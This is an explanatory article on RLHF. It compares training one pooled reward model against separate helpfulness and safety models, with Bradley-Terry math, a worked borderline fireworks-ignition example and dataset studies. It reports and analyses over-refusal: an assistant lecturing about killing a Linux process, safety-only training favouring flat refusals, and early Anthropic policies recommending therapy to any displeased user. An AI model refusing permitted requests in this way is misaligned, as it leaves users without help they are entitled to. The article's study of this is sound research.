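# Separate helpfulness and safety models in the preference training of language models

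## How human comparisons become a training signal

Developers of chat assistants rarely have a formula for a good answer, so they show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the assistant's language model (a neural network that writes text one word fragment at a time) to produce answers like the ones people chose. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the method emerged as a way to handle problems that are hard to specify and became best known through the release of ChatGPT.

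"Better" can mean more than one thing, since an answer may do exactly what the user asked and also make it easier to hurt someone. Many developers therefore collect judgements of both helpfulness and safety. They then have to decide whether to train one scoring model on both kinds of judgement or a separate model on each.

### Four answers to one request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) discusses a borderline request. A user asks what battery type, wire length, current and circuit resistance will reliably set off a small charge of pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from 25 metres away. The user may run firework displays, have a physics exercise to finish, or be building a weapon, and the wording doesn't show which.

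An assistant could reply in at least four ways. A full answer includes every figure. A partial answer explains in general terms how an electrical firing circuit works and why circuits fail, but leaves out the figures. In a refusal with alternatives, the assistant declines, but points to the professional standards for displays and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offers to draft a list of questions for a supplier. In a flat refusal, it only apologizes. OpenAI's o3 model gave the full answer to this request, but a flat refusal to a blunter wording that asked for the same figures. The later GPT-5 gave something close to the refusal with alternatives.

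If annotators compared these answers two at a time for helpfulness, most would probably rank the full answer first, then the partial answer, the refusal with alternatives, and the flat refusal. User research supports ranking the flat refusal below the partial answer and the refusal with alternatives. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, cites work in which people found brief denials less useful than replies that inform or redirect. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu et al., 2025) found that people prefer general information without actionable detail to a bare refusal.

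If annotators are asked which answer is safer, the full answer falls from first place to last on any reading of the question. The flat refusal arguably ranks first, since it contains nothing that anyone could misuse, and the other two fall in between. The order among those three is less certain than the order on helpfulness. An annotator who only checks whether an answer is unsafe will find all three acceptable and pick almost at random, while another might consider referring the user to a licensed technician safer than refusing outright.

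How far the two rankings diverge depends on the definitions that annotators receive. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, defines helpfulness as how well an answer fulfils the user's request and provides the requested information, and safety as whether the answer complies with Meta's safety guidelines. Its example of a helpful but unsafe answer is detailed instructions for making a bomb. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness by clarity, relevance and quality, separately from harm. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from hate speech to financial crime.

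OpenAI's definition of helpfulness is wider. Yuan and colleagues distinguish direct helpfulness, which is doing the task, from indirect helpfulness, which is serving the user's underlying goals and well-being through relevant alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal. In their training setup, an answer earns a high helpfulness score if it does well on either. Under that rule, the refusal with alternatives could score as well as the full answer, and much of the disagreement over the fireworks request would disappear before any model was trained. A developer can therefore reduce the conflict by rewriting the instructions, so when a later design appears to have removed it, the instructions may be part of the reason.

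A characteristic failure of safety training is over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the assistant could have answered safely. In Lambert's example, a user asks how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program, and receives a lecture on the ethics of harming living beings. Lambert blames such failures less on RLHF itself than on the balance that developers wrote into their data guidelines, and on deployment settings such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). These failures have become less prominent since 2023. A flat refusal of the fireworks request is an over-refusal only if the partial answer is safe, a judgment that belongs in the safety guidelines.

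### From choices to scores

A comparison label records which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator preferred on a stated criterion. The assistant will also produce answers that no annotator has seen, so developers train a reward model, a network that takes any prompt and answer and returns a single score. They usually start with a language model and add a small output layer that produces the score.

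The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r and that annotators choose the higher-scoring answer more often, but not always:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a growing gap takes the probability towards certainty. The reward model then learns by making the annotators' actual choices as probable as it can, which amounts to minimising the average, over all comparison labels, of the loss

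L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose a reward model for helpfulness gives the full answer a score of 2 and the partial answer a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 in 100 annotators would choose the full answer. If the next annotator does, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chooses the partial answer, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap with an update about 2.7 times as strong. With many labels on the same pair, the updates balance when the predicted share matches the observed share. The gap settles at about 1 if 73 of 100 annotators choose the full answer, and at about 2.9 if 95 do.

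### What comparisons cannot fix

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. If every answer to the fireworks request gained 10 points, the predicted probabilities and the loss would stay the same, so developers could not distinguish the new scores from the old ones with any number of comparison labels.

The free constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistics, states that fixing one constant determines every score only if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. No such chain connects different prompts in RLHF, because annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. They never compare an answer to the fireworks request with an answer to a request for a cake recipe, so the scores for each prompt have their own arbitrary zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues,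 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by some function f(x) of the prompt x, because they then imply the same preferences.

A single network usually scores every prompt, so its offsets are unlikely to vary wildly between prompts, and developers often shift the scores so that they average zero. But zero then marks the average answer in the data, which may be good or terrible. A safety reward model, meaning one trained mainly on safety comparisons so that a higher score means a safer answer, can therefore score the flat refusal above the full answer without containing any information on whether either is safe. Suppose it gives the full answer −3. Adding 5 points to every answer to that prompt raises the full answer to +2 and fits every comparison label exactly as well. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and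 colleagues, 2024) points out that shifting the scores changes the meaning of a rule that the average safety score must exceed a fixed number, but cancels out of a rule that the new model must beat an older one by a fixed margin.

A score gap of 1 means the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that an annotator will choose the higher-scoring answer. It does not measure how much more helpful or harmful one answer is. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank*, a binary choice conveys the direction of a preference and not its strength. If 95 of 100 annotators prefer the more neatly formatted of two recipes, while only 73 of 100 notice that one of two chemistry answers contains a dangerous step and choose the other, the formatting pair ends up with nearly three times the score gap of the chemistry pair. This may be tolerable within one criterion, but it also means that helpfulness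 and safety scores have no common unit, so adding them requires a conversion rate that comes from outside the labels.

### From scores to a trained model

RLHF has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example conversations until it can follow requests. They then collect comparison labels and fit the reward model. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the language model a policy at this stage and treat it as a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y to each prompt x.

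Simply maximising the score would go wrong. The reward model is a stand-in for what people want, and Lambert describes training runs in which the score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. The usual objective therefore carries a second term:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, normally the model from the first step, by averaging log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows large when the policy often generates answers that the reference model would almost never give. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it: the reward model is accurate only on text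 similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026.

The objective has an exact solution that can be worked out by hand. The best policy gives each answer its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In this example, the reference model gives each of the four fireworks answers a quarter of the time, and β is 1. The scores below are invented, but they follow the two rankings described above.

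| Answer | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Share if trained on helpfulness alone | Share if trained on safety alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.0 | −3.0 | 65% | 1% |
| Partial answer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 24% | 19% |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9% | 31% |
| Flat refusal | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2% | 50% |

*Shares are rounded.*

An assistant trained on helpfulness alone gives the user the firing circuit about two times in three. One trained on safety alone refuses without offering any help half the time, even though a safe partial answer is available. This over-refusal can occur even when annotators make no mistakes, because saying nothing scores well on the safety criterion.

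In the same calculation, adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because the rescaling removes it. The arbitrary zero point therefore does no harm when people use the scores only to rank answers to one prompt, but it becomes a problem when someone reads a score as a verdict. The scale, also arbitrary, always matters. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, and raises the full answer from 65 to 87 per cent under the helpfulness scores.

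### One reward model or two

Developers want neither extreme in the table, so they have to train the policy on both criteria. In the pooled design, helpfulness and safety comparisons go into one dataset, which is used to train one reward model, and the policy trains on that model's score. In the separate design, each criterion has its own labels and its own model, and a combination rule, a formula chosen by the developer, turns the two scores into one training signal. Meta used two reward models to train Llama 2, and Dai and colleagues paired a reward model with a model of harmfulness that limits what the policy may do.

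Separating helpfulness from safety spares annotators from having to weigh one against the other. An annotator asked which of two answers about fireworks is better overall must balance usefulness against danger by a private standard that the label does not record. With separate questions, each model learns from labels for a single quality, and developers can inspect and change how the two are weighed.

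Helpfulness and safety still have to be weighed against each other, because the user receives one reply. Adding the two scores in the table ranks the partial answer first. Counting safety twice ties it with the refusal with alternatives, and counting safety four times ranks the flat refusal first. The labels are the same in each case, and they don't show which weighting is right. A developer might set a limit on harm instead of choosing a weight, but then someone has to choose the limit, and the comparisons supply no zero to measure it from. Separate models may therefore not remove the conflict between helpfulness and safety, but only move it out of the reward model and into the annotators' instructions, the combination rule or the safety threshold. Whether that is so, and whether the conflict is easier to handle there, depends on the particular design.

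## What one pooled model learns from conflicting labels

A pooled reward model gives each answer a single score for both helpfulness and safety. This works when both criteria favour the same answer. A pooling conflict arises when annotators label the same pair of answers in opposite directions under the two criteria and the model gets no information about which criterion each label followed. For the fireworks request, annotators prefer the full answer on helpfulness but the refusal with alternatives on safety. In a pooled dataset, these two labels look like two people disagreeing about one question.

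### The data mixture as a weight

Suppose that 80 per cent of annotators prefer the full answer to the refusal with alternatives when judging helpfulness, and 10 per cent do when judging safety. (These percentages are not derived from the scores in the earlier table.) To reproduce a share p, a reward model needs a score gap of logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the inverse of the sigmoid. A separate helpfulness model would therefore score the full answer 1.39 points higher than the refusal, and a separate safety model would score it 2.20 points lower.

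Now pool the labels, and let w be the fraction that come from helpfulness annotators. The share of all labels that choose the full answer is

q = 0.8w + 0.1(1 − w).

As before, training converges when the predicted share matches the observed share, q, so the pooled model's score gap is logit(q). The model therefore fits the average of the two shares, weighted by their proportions in the mixture.

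With half the labels from each criterion, q is 0.45 and the gap is −0.20, so the refusal scores slightly higher. With 70 per cent helpfulness labels, q is 0.59 and the gap is +0.36, so the full answer scores higher. The annotators and their opinions are the same in both cases, so the data mixture acts as an unstated weight on the two criteria. The sign flips when helpfulness labels make up 57 per cent of the data, and a developer could pass that point without noticing, for instance because helpfulness labels were cheaper to collect.

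The pooled gap differs from a weighted sum of the two separate gaps. At equal weights that sum would be −0.41, about twice the pooled gap, and it would change sign when helpfulness labels made up 61 per cent of the mixture instead of 57. The difference grows when annotators are close to unanimous. Suppose the requested details were more dangerous, so that only 1 per cent chose the full answer on safety. The safety reward model's gap would more than double, from −2.20 to −4.60. At an even mixture, the pooled gap would move only from −0.20 to −0.38, and it could never fall below −0.41, because helpfulness labels favouring the full answer make up 40 per cent of all labels. Once helpfulness labels pass 62.5 per cent of the mixture, those favouring the full answer make up more than half of all labels, so the pooled model ranks it first even if every safety annotator rejects it.

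Real mixtures can be that lopsided. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes HH-RLHF, the best-known public dataset of this kind. Anthropic, the AI company that built it, collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness, its word for safety. Most of the paper's experiments used about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, or 69 per cent helpfulness. A model trained on this data doesn't necessarily ignore safety, because the calculation above concerns labels on the same pair, and Anthropic's two groups of annotators mostly held different conversations.

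### Hidden context

The missing criterion is one case of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, which is information that affects the annotators' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. The paper writes the value of an answer a as u(a, z), where z might be the annotator's identity, a passing error of judgement, or the criterion being applied. The reward model receives only a, so it has to average over z somehow.

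Their main theorem is that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, given unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to fit any set of scores. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is here the average probability that a label favours it over another answer. The table below applies the theorem to the four fireworks answers, using the invented scores from the earlier table and leaving out comparisons of an answer with itself.

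| Answer | Borda count, 20% helpfulness labels | Borda count, 50% | Borda count, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Partial answer | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Flat refusal | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

Changing only the proportions of the dataset moves the top answer from the flat refusal to the partial answer to the full answer. With Borda counts, the ranking of two answers also depends on which other answers are in the data. At a 70 per cent helpfulness share, 52 in 100 labels rank the full answer above the partial one, but the pooled model scores the partial answer slightly higher because the partial answer does better against the two refusals.

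Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover each answer's average value across the two criteria from comparisons alone, however many it has. An ordinary least-squares fit could do so if annotators reported values as numbers. They give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, while a minority need the information badly. Each comparison counts as one vote, whether it reflects a mild preference or an urgent need, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. A severe danger reflected in only a minority of labels could be outvoted in the same way. The researchers add that giving extreme preferences more weight could also be dangerous, so their result isn't a simple argument for replacing one kind of average with another.

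The pooled ranking generally does match the ranking by average value if the hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. That isn't the case here, because switching from helpfulness to safety moves the full answer from first place to last but hardly affects the partial one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one reward model on helpfulness labels, one on harmlessness labels and one on both. Each model then scored 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into doing something harmful. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4 per cent of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7 per cent and the pooled model in 25.1 per cent. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the pooled model was right 68.2 per cent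 of the time, close to the helpfulness model's 72.6 per cent, while the harmlessness model did no better than chance.

The researchers proposed a fix that keeps a single model but has it output a range of possible scores for each answer. The range tends to be wide where the labels conflict. If a developer then judges each answer by the bottom of its range (they used the 1st percentile), an answer that is helpful on one criterion and harmful on the other scores badly. The better of their two versions cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4 per cent and lowered helpfulness accuracy by only two points. The improvement came entirely from using the bottom of the range. When the researchers used the middle instead, the same models did worse than the ordinary pooled model. Someone therefore still has to decide how cautious to be, and choosing the percentile is one more way to set the trade-off. The researchers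 note that explicitly combining separate models could also work, but only if somebody recorded which criterion each label followed.

### When the prompt reveals the criterion

The 25 per cent figure depends on an extra step. When the researchers first trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, the pooled model handled both criteria, because the two halves of the dataset contain different kinds of prompt. Most helpfulness prompts are innocent requests, and most harmlessness prompts are attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The model learned to recognise the kind of prompt and apply the matching criterion. To create a real conflict, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data under the opposite criterion. Their experiment therefore shows what happens when the criterion is hidden, which their first attempt shows is often not the case.

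The best argument for pooling is that one model can learn both kinds of label. Bai and colleagues suggested that their pooled models might first classify the conversation and then score it accordingly. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on sets of 42,000 comparisons that ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10 per cent. Models trained on only one kind of label did far worse than chance on the other, systematically picking the wrong answer. Models trained on a mixture learned both, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions.

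A second experiment kept the data fixed and multiplied the loss on harmlessness comparisons by a factor between 1 and 10. Raising the factor from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4 per cent in the smallest model and by 1.5 per cent in the largest. Factors of 2 or 3 gave better average accuracy over the two test sets than the default of 1. That seems natural, because the data contain fewer harmlessness comparisons and a factor of 2 makes the two kinds of label count about equally. A developer who trains one pooled model can therefore set the weight deliberately, although it still acts through the averaging described above.

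Classifying prompts only partly solves the pooled model's problem, because a model can learn when to apply each criterion without learning how to weigh the two on one prompt. That is probably enough for a plain request to plan a robbery or fix a spreadsheet. The fireworks request is harder because its wording fits both kinds of conversation. The model scores the full answer higher if it treats the prompt as an ordinary request for help, and a refusal higher if it treats it as an attack. The trade-off then depends on which prompts the developer sent to which annotators, and that is no easier to inspect than the proportions of the dataset.

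Bai and colleagues had a related problem when they trained policies on their pooled scores. Early on, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn, since the policy only has to recognise a harmful request. The data made the problem worse because annotators in the harmlessness task picked the more harmful of two answers, so the labels contained plenty of information about what to avoid but very little about how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. The researchers had already adjusted the mixture of labels to balance the two goals, and they partly fixed the problem by adjusting the mixture of prompts as well, using a larger fraction of helpfulness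 prompts during reinforcement learning.

### Interference inside small reward models

Even when prompts mostly reveal the criterion, one network has to learn both criteria. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested whether this makes a reward model worse. They trained each of six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, separately on the helpful half of HH-RLHF, the harmless half, and both together. Three runs of each combination produced 54 reward models. They tested these on 25 tasks from three public benchmarks, in which a reward model has to score the right answer above one or more wrong ones.

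Some of the results appear below. XSTest contains prompts that an assistant should refuse, along with harmless prompts that use alarming words, like the earlier question about killing a Linux process. AlpacaEval Easy pairs a strong assistant's answer with a weak one's. The LLMBar task is adversarial and penalises answers that are only superficially helpful.

| Task | Harmless-only | Helpful-only | Mixed |
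|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, should respond | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 95.8 | 0.2 | 41.6 |
| AlpacaEval Easy | 17.8 | 87.4 | 88.4 |
| LLMBar, adversarial (neighbour) | 74.3 | 23.5 | 21.4 |

*Accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six language models, from Tanwar and Atanasova.*

On XSTest, the harmless-only model favours refusal almost regardless of the prompt, and the helpful-only model favours answering. If the two halves of the test count equally, both score about 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and the mixed model scores 75. Only the mixed model usefully distinguishes dangerous prompts from ones that only look alarming. In the row on dangerous requests, however, the mixed model scores the harmful answer above the refusal more than half the time.

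Tanwar and Atanasova draw a more negative conclusion about mixing. They measure retention, the fraction of cases answered correctly by at least one specialist that the mixed model also gets right. Retention averaged 0.62 on the harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks, which they take as evidence of substantial interference between the two objectives.

The measure is demanding, though, because two specialists that fail in opposite directions will, between them, get almost everything right. To match them, a single model would have to identify which one is right on each prompt. Some of what the mixed model fails to retain may also not be worth having. The harmless-only model does well on the LLMBar task, which the researchers interpret as robustness against deceptive answers. A simpler explanation is that it gives lower scores to any answer that looks helpful, which works on LLMBar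 because many of the answers there only look helpful. This would also explain why it scored the weak assistant's answer above the strong one's in 82 per cent of the AlpacaEval pairs.

The study's evidence from inside the networks is harder to explain away. For each specialist model, the researchers identified the neurons (the network's individual computing units) that were most active on its own kind of data. Setting these neurons to zero in the harmless-only model lowered its score on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly improved its helpfulness. Doing the same to the helpful-only model lowered its score on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised its score on harmlessness tasks by about 5. The two sets of neurons overlapped by about 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for random sets of the same size.

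In the mixed model, zeroing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while zeroing the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by about a point or less. This alone proves little, since neurons that are very active in both specialists probably matter to almost anything the network does. The researchers got stronger evidence by replacing the shared neurons' activity in the mixed model with activity copied from one specialist, then from the other. They scored each comparison +1 if the two changes moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.50, against +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons, so the two specialists use the same neurons in conflicting ways. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, too close to zero to mean much.

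### What larger models might change

Pooling may therefore cause two separate problems. First, the model averages opposite labels, which follows from the loss function. The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, so a bigger network would not fix this problem when the prompt doesn't indicate which criterion applies. Second, the two criteria can interfere with each other when a network with limited capacity learns both. Tanwar and Atanasova trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, where the prompt usually indicates the criterion, so they were probably measuring mostly interference.

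The results of Bai and colleagues suggest that interference may well shrink as models get larger, but the newer study found this in only one of its two model families. In SmolLM2, the mixed model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons was about 6 points below the specialists' at 135 million parameters and only 1 point below at 1.7 billion. In the older GPT-2 family, the gap was about 5 points in the smallest model and 6 in the largest.

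Evidence from larger reward models is indirect. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 19 of them, including general-purpose assistants acting as judges, on 37 kinds of helpfulness scenario and 12 kinds of harmlessness scenario. Among the top ten, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57, and the researchers concluded that it is hard for a reward model to be competitive at both.

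That conclusion seems too strong. The leaderboard orders models by their average over both criteria, so a model that is weak on one ranks near the top only if it is strong on the other. Selecting the top models therefore tends to produce a negative correlation by itself. Across all 19 models, the two scores are positively correlated. GPT-4o, the overall leader, had the best accuracy on harmlessness pairs, at 81.4 per cent, and came within 2.3 points of the best on helpfulness pairs. The benchmark also wasn't designed to compare pooled training with separate training, since its models differ in size, data and method.

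The largest pooled model in these training experiments is still the 52-billion-parameter one from 2022, and the only experiment that deliberately hid the criterion used a 7-billion-parameter model. None of the experiments compares a pooled model with a separate pair at the size of today's leading systems, or has people label the same borderline answers under both criteria. If the account above is right, such a test would show little difference between the pooled model and the pair on prompts that clearly belong to one criterion, but a persistent difference on requests like the fireworks question.

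## Separating the labels and the models

A developer can separate helpfulness from safety in the labels, by asking annotators about each instead of asking which answer is better overall, or in the models, by training a scoring model for each. Training two models requires both kinds of label, but a developer can also train one model on both kinds, as Anthropic did when it trained pooled reward models on HH-RLHF.

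Annotators who are asked about helpfulness and safety separately don't have to weigh one against the other. Training a separate model on each set of labels also avoids having a single network average labels that conflict. Most published comparisons make both changes at once, so working out which one produced an improvement takes some care.

### Two questions about the same answers

Annotators for HH-RLHF mostly judged helpfulness and harmlessness on different conversations, so their labels can't show how the two judgements compare on a single answer. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) released what they believed to be the first dataset that ranks the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The same group at Peking University used this labelling scheme for Safe RLHF, and Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) extended it in *PKU-SafeRLHF*.

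In the first stage of labelling, an annotator reads one prompt with one answer and checks the pair against a list of harm categories. The safety label applies to the pair as a whole, so a good reply to a malicious question can still count as safe. In the second stage, the annotator sees several answers to one prompt, with their safety labels attached, and ranks them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each ranking of k answers yields k(k − 1)/2 comparison labels. Safe RLHF used three to six answers per prompt, which gives between 3 and 15 comparisons on each criterion.

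| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16,851 | 44,600 |
| Answers with safety labels | 99,734 | 265,000 |
| Comparisons | 361,903 on each criterion | 166,800 |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
| Severity levels | None | Three |
| Annotators | About 70 | 28, with help from GPT-4 |

*Figures for BeaverTails refer to the larger of its two releases.*

PKU-SafeRLHF also grades unsafe answers by severity. Minor harm breaks no law and needs no outside help. Moderate harm may injure or even kill individuals and calls for professional or government intervention, while severe harm affects whole groups and calls for a national or international response. These levels give some indication of how large a harm is, which comparisons between answers don't show. The researchers used the levels to train a moderation classifier, but not in the loss for their cost model, which scores harmfulness.

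The labels depend heavily on the annotators' written guides. Under the BeaverTails guide, annotators ranking helpfulness consider only whether an answer does what was asked, ignoring law and morality, so a more detailed crime plan counts as more helpful. Annotators ranking harmlessness must place every safe answer above every unsafe one. Among safe answers, they rank one that offers advice, facts or legal grounds above a bare refusal.

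For the fireworks request, annotators who followed that last rule would rank the refusal with alternatives above the flat refusal on safety as well as on helpfulness. If those two answers swapped safety scores in the earlier table, a policy trained on safety alone would give the refusal with alternatives 50 per cent of the time and the flat refusal 31 per cent, instead of the reverse. The guide would therefore remove some of the pressure towards over-refusal before any model was trained.

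The safety labels are necessary because the safer of two answers may still be dangerous. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated 82.2 per cent of the preferred answers in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe. Treating the preferred answers as examples of good behaviour would therefore mean training mostly on text that GPT-4o-mini rated unsafe.

The safety label also depends on a policy. When *CourtGuard* (2026) applied a stricter rubric to PKU-SafeRLHF, some labels flipped, mainly on borderline answers that presented facts relevant to harm in a neutral tone. The partial answer about fireworks seems to be of this kind, so asking about helpfulness and safety separately doesn't settle whether it is safe.

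### Whether two questions produce better labels

Dai and colleagues compared their separate questions about helpfulness and safety with a single question about overall preference. They had annotators answer only the single question for answers from the first round of Safe RLHF, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Annotators agreed with one another 61.65 per cent of the time on the single question, compared with 69.00 per cent on the helpfulness question and 66.53 per cent on the safety question.

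Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so all three figures show a lot of disagreement. If annotators split in the same proportion on every pair of answers, 69 per cent agreement would mean that about 81 in 100 preferred one answer, and 61.65 per cent would mean about 74 in 100. Part of the disagreement on the single question seems to come from weighing the two criteria against each other, but annotators also disagree about what is helpful and what is safe.

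Some of the improvement on safety may come from the ranking procedure. Annotators saw the safety labels and had to rank safe answers above unsafe ones, so whenever two answers had different labels, the labels alone determined their order. Helpfulness had no such rule, so its seven-point improvement is better evidence for asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately.

The improvement may also not be very stable. In the larger BeaverTails release, Ji and colleagues asked about helpfulness and harmlessness separately and found agreement of 62.39 per cent on helpfulness and 60.91 per cent on harmlessness, about the same as for Dai and colleagues' single question. Agreement therefore varied about as much between two projects by the same group, using much the same scheme, as it did between the two schemes within one project.

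Annotators agreed much more often on the BeaverTails safety labels, at 81.68 per cent, although random guesses would again agree about half the time. People seem to find it easier to judge whether an answer is safe than which of two answers is safer. This would make sense if many pairs contain two acceptable answers or two clearly harmful ones.

Dai and colleagues report a larger difference in quality checks, in which researchers inspected 10 per cent of the data. They approved at least 90 per cent of the labels under the separate scheme but less than 80 per cent under the single question. The contract with the labelling company may explain part of this gap, since the researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90 per cent of the sample.

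The annotators also took a long time to reach that standard. Ji and colleagues rejected every batch in the first two weeks of work on BeaverTails. Over two months, agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 60–70 per cent to 88–92 per cent. If the annotators who later answered the single question had less practice at it, that may partly explain their lower approval rate.

The early failures occurred even though annotators were already ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators judged safety and ranked the answers in one pass, and they often disagreed with the researchers about what counts as a harmless reply to a harmful prompt. A recurring dispute was whether a factual error makes an answer unsafe. Under the final guide, it does only if the error concerns safety, law or morality. For example, false reassurance about eating a large amount of salt is unsafe, but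 a muddled account of an election is safe.

Agreement rose by about 15 per cent after the researchers made the safety judgement a separate stage and broke it into yes-or-no questions about the 14 categories. Annotators made two rankings both before and after the change, so the improvement came from defining harm more precisely. A developer could probably get some of that improvement while still asking for one overall preference.

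Two questions can also be harder to understand than one. In early consultations, Dai and colleagues found that annotators might struggle with "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", and wrote two guides to help. They also screened about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answers at least 90 per cent of the time. The agreement figures show that selected and trained annotators can separate the criteria. They are weaker evidence about ordinary users, who may find it odd to call a detailed plan for a crime helpful.

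For PKU-SafeRLHF, the group gave annotators more help by having GPT-4 propose harm categories and severity levels, with an explanation, before they decided. Ji and colleagues report that crowdworkers agreed with researchers 83.8 per cent of the time and with GPT-4 82.3 per cent. The labelling was more consistent than in the earlier work, but the agreement with GPT-4 isn't independent, because annotators had seen its suggestions.

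### How often the rankings conflict

The case for separation depends on how often the more helpful answer is also the less safe one. PKU-SafeRLHF ranks the same pairs of answers for both helpfulness and safety, so anyone with the data could count the disagreements, but Ji and colleagues don't report the rate. Their paper includes two labelled examples, and the rankings agree in only one of them.

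In one example, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer suggests using an intermediary, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. Annotators ranked the warning higher on both harmlessness and helpfulness. In the other example, both answers describe ways to break into a government database, and annotators judged the more helpful answer to be more harmful.

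The bribery label is surprising if helpfulness means doing what the user asked. The annotators may have thought the bribery advice was poor, since the PKU-SafeRLHF guide puts accuracy first. Or their disapproval of the request may have affected the helpfulness ranking, even though the form asked about helpfulness and safety separately.

If the helpfulness labels do partly reflect safety, a policy trained on helpfulness alone should become somewhat safer. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) provide a hint of this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on Safe RLHF data and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Ordinary reinforcement learning, presumably on the helpfulness reward alone, had a win rate of 72.5 per cent on helpfulness and 60.7 per cent on harmlessness, compared with 79.4 and 76.5 per cent for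 Safe RLHF.

I would not lean on this result.

The Safe RLHF policy also ended with a higher average helpfulness reward than the policy from the ordinary run, 4.05 against 2.78. A policy trained only to maximise that reward should do at least as well as one that must also limit harm, so the ordinary run may have stopped well short of its optimum or used a different signal. A model this small might also look less harmful only because its answers became more coherent.

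In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues found no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness score and its safety label. Taken at face value, this would mean that safe answers are more helpful than unsafe ones about half the time. But helpfulness scores for different prompts have no common zero, so pooling them could hide a strong relationship among answers to the same prompt.

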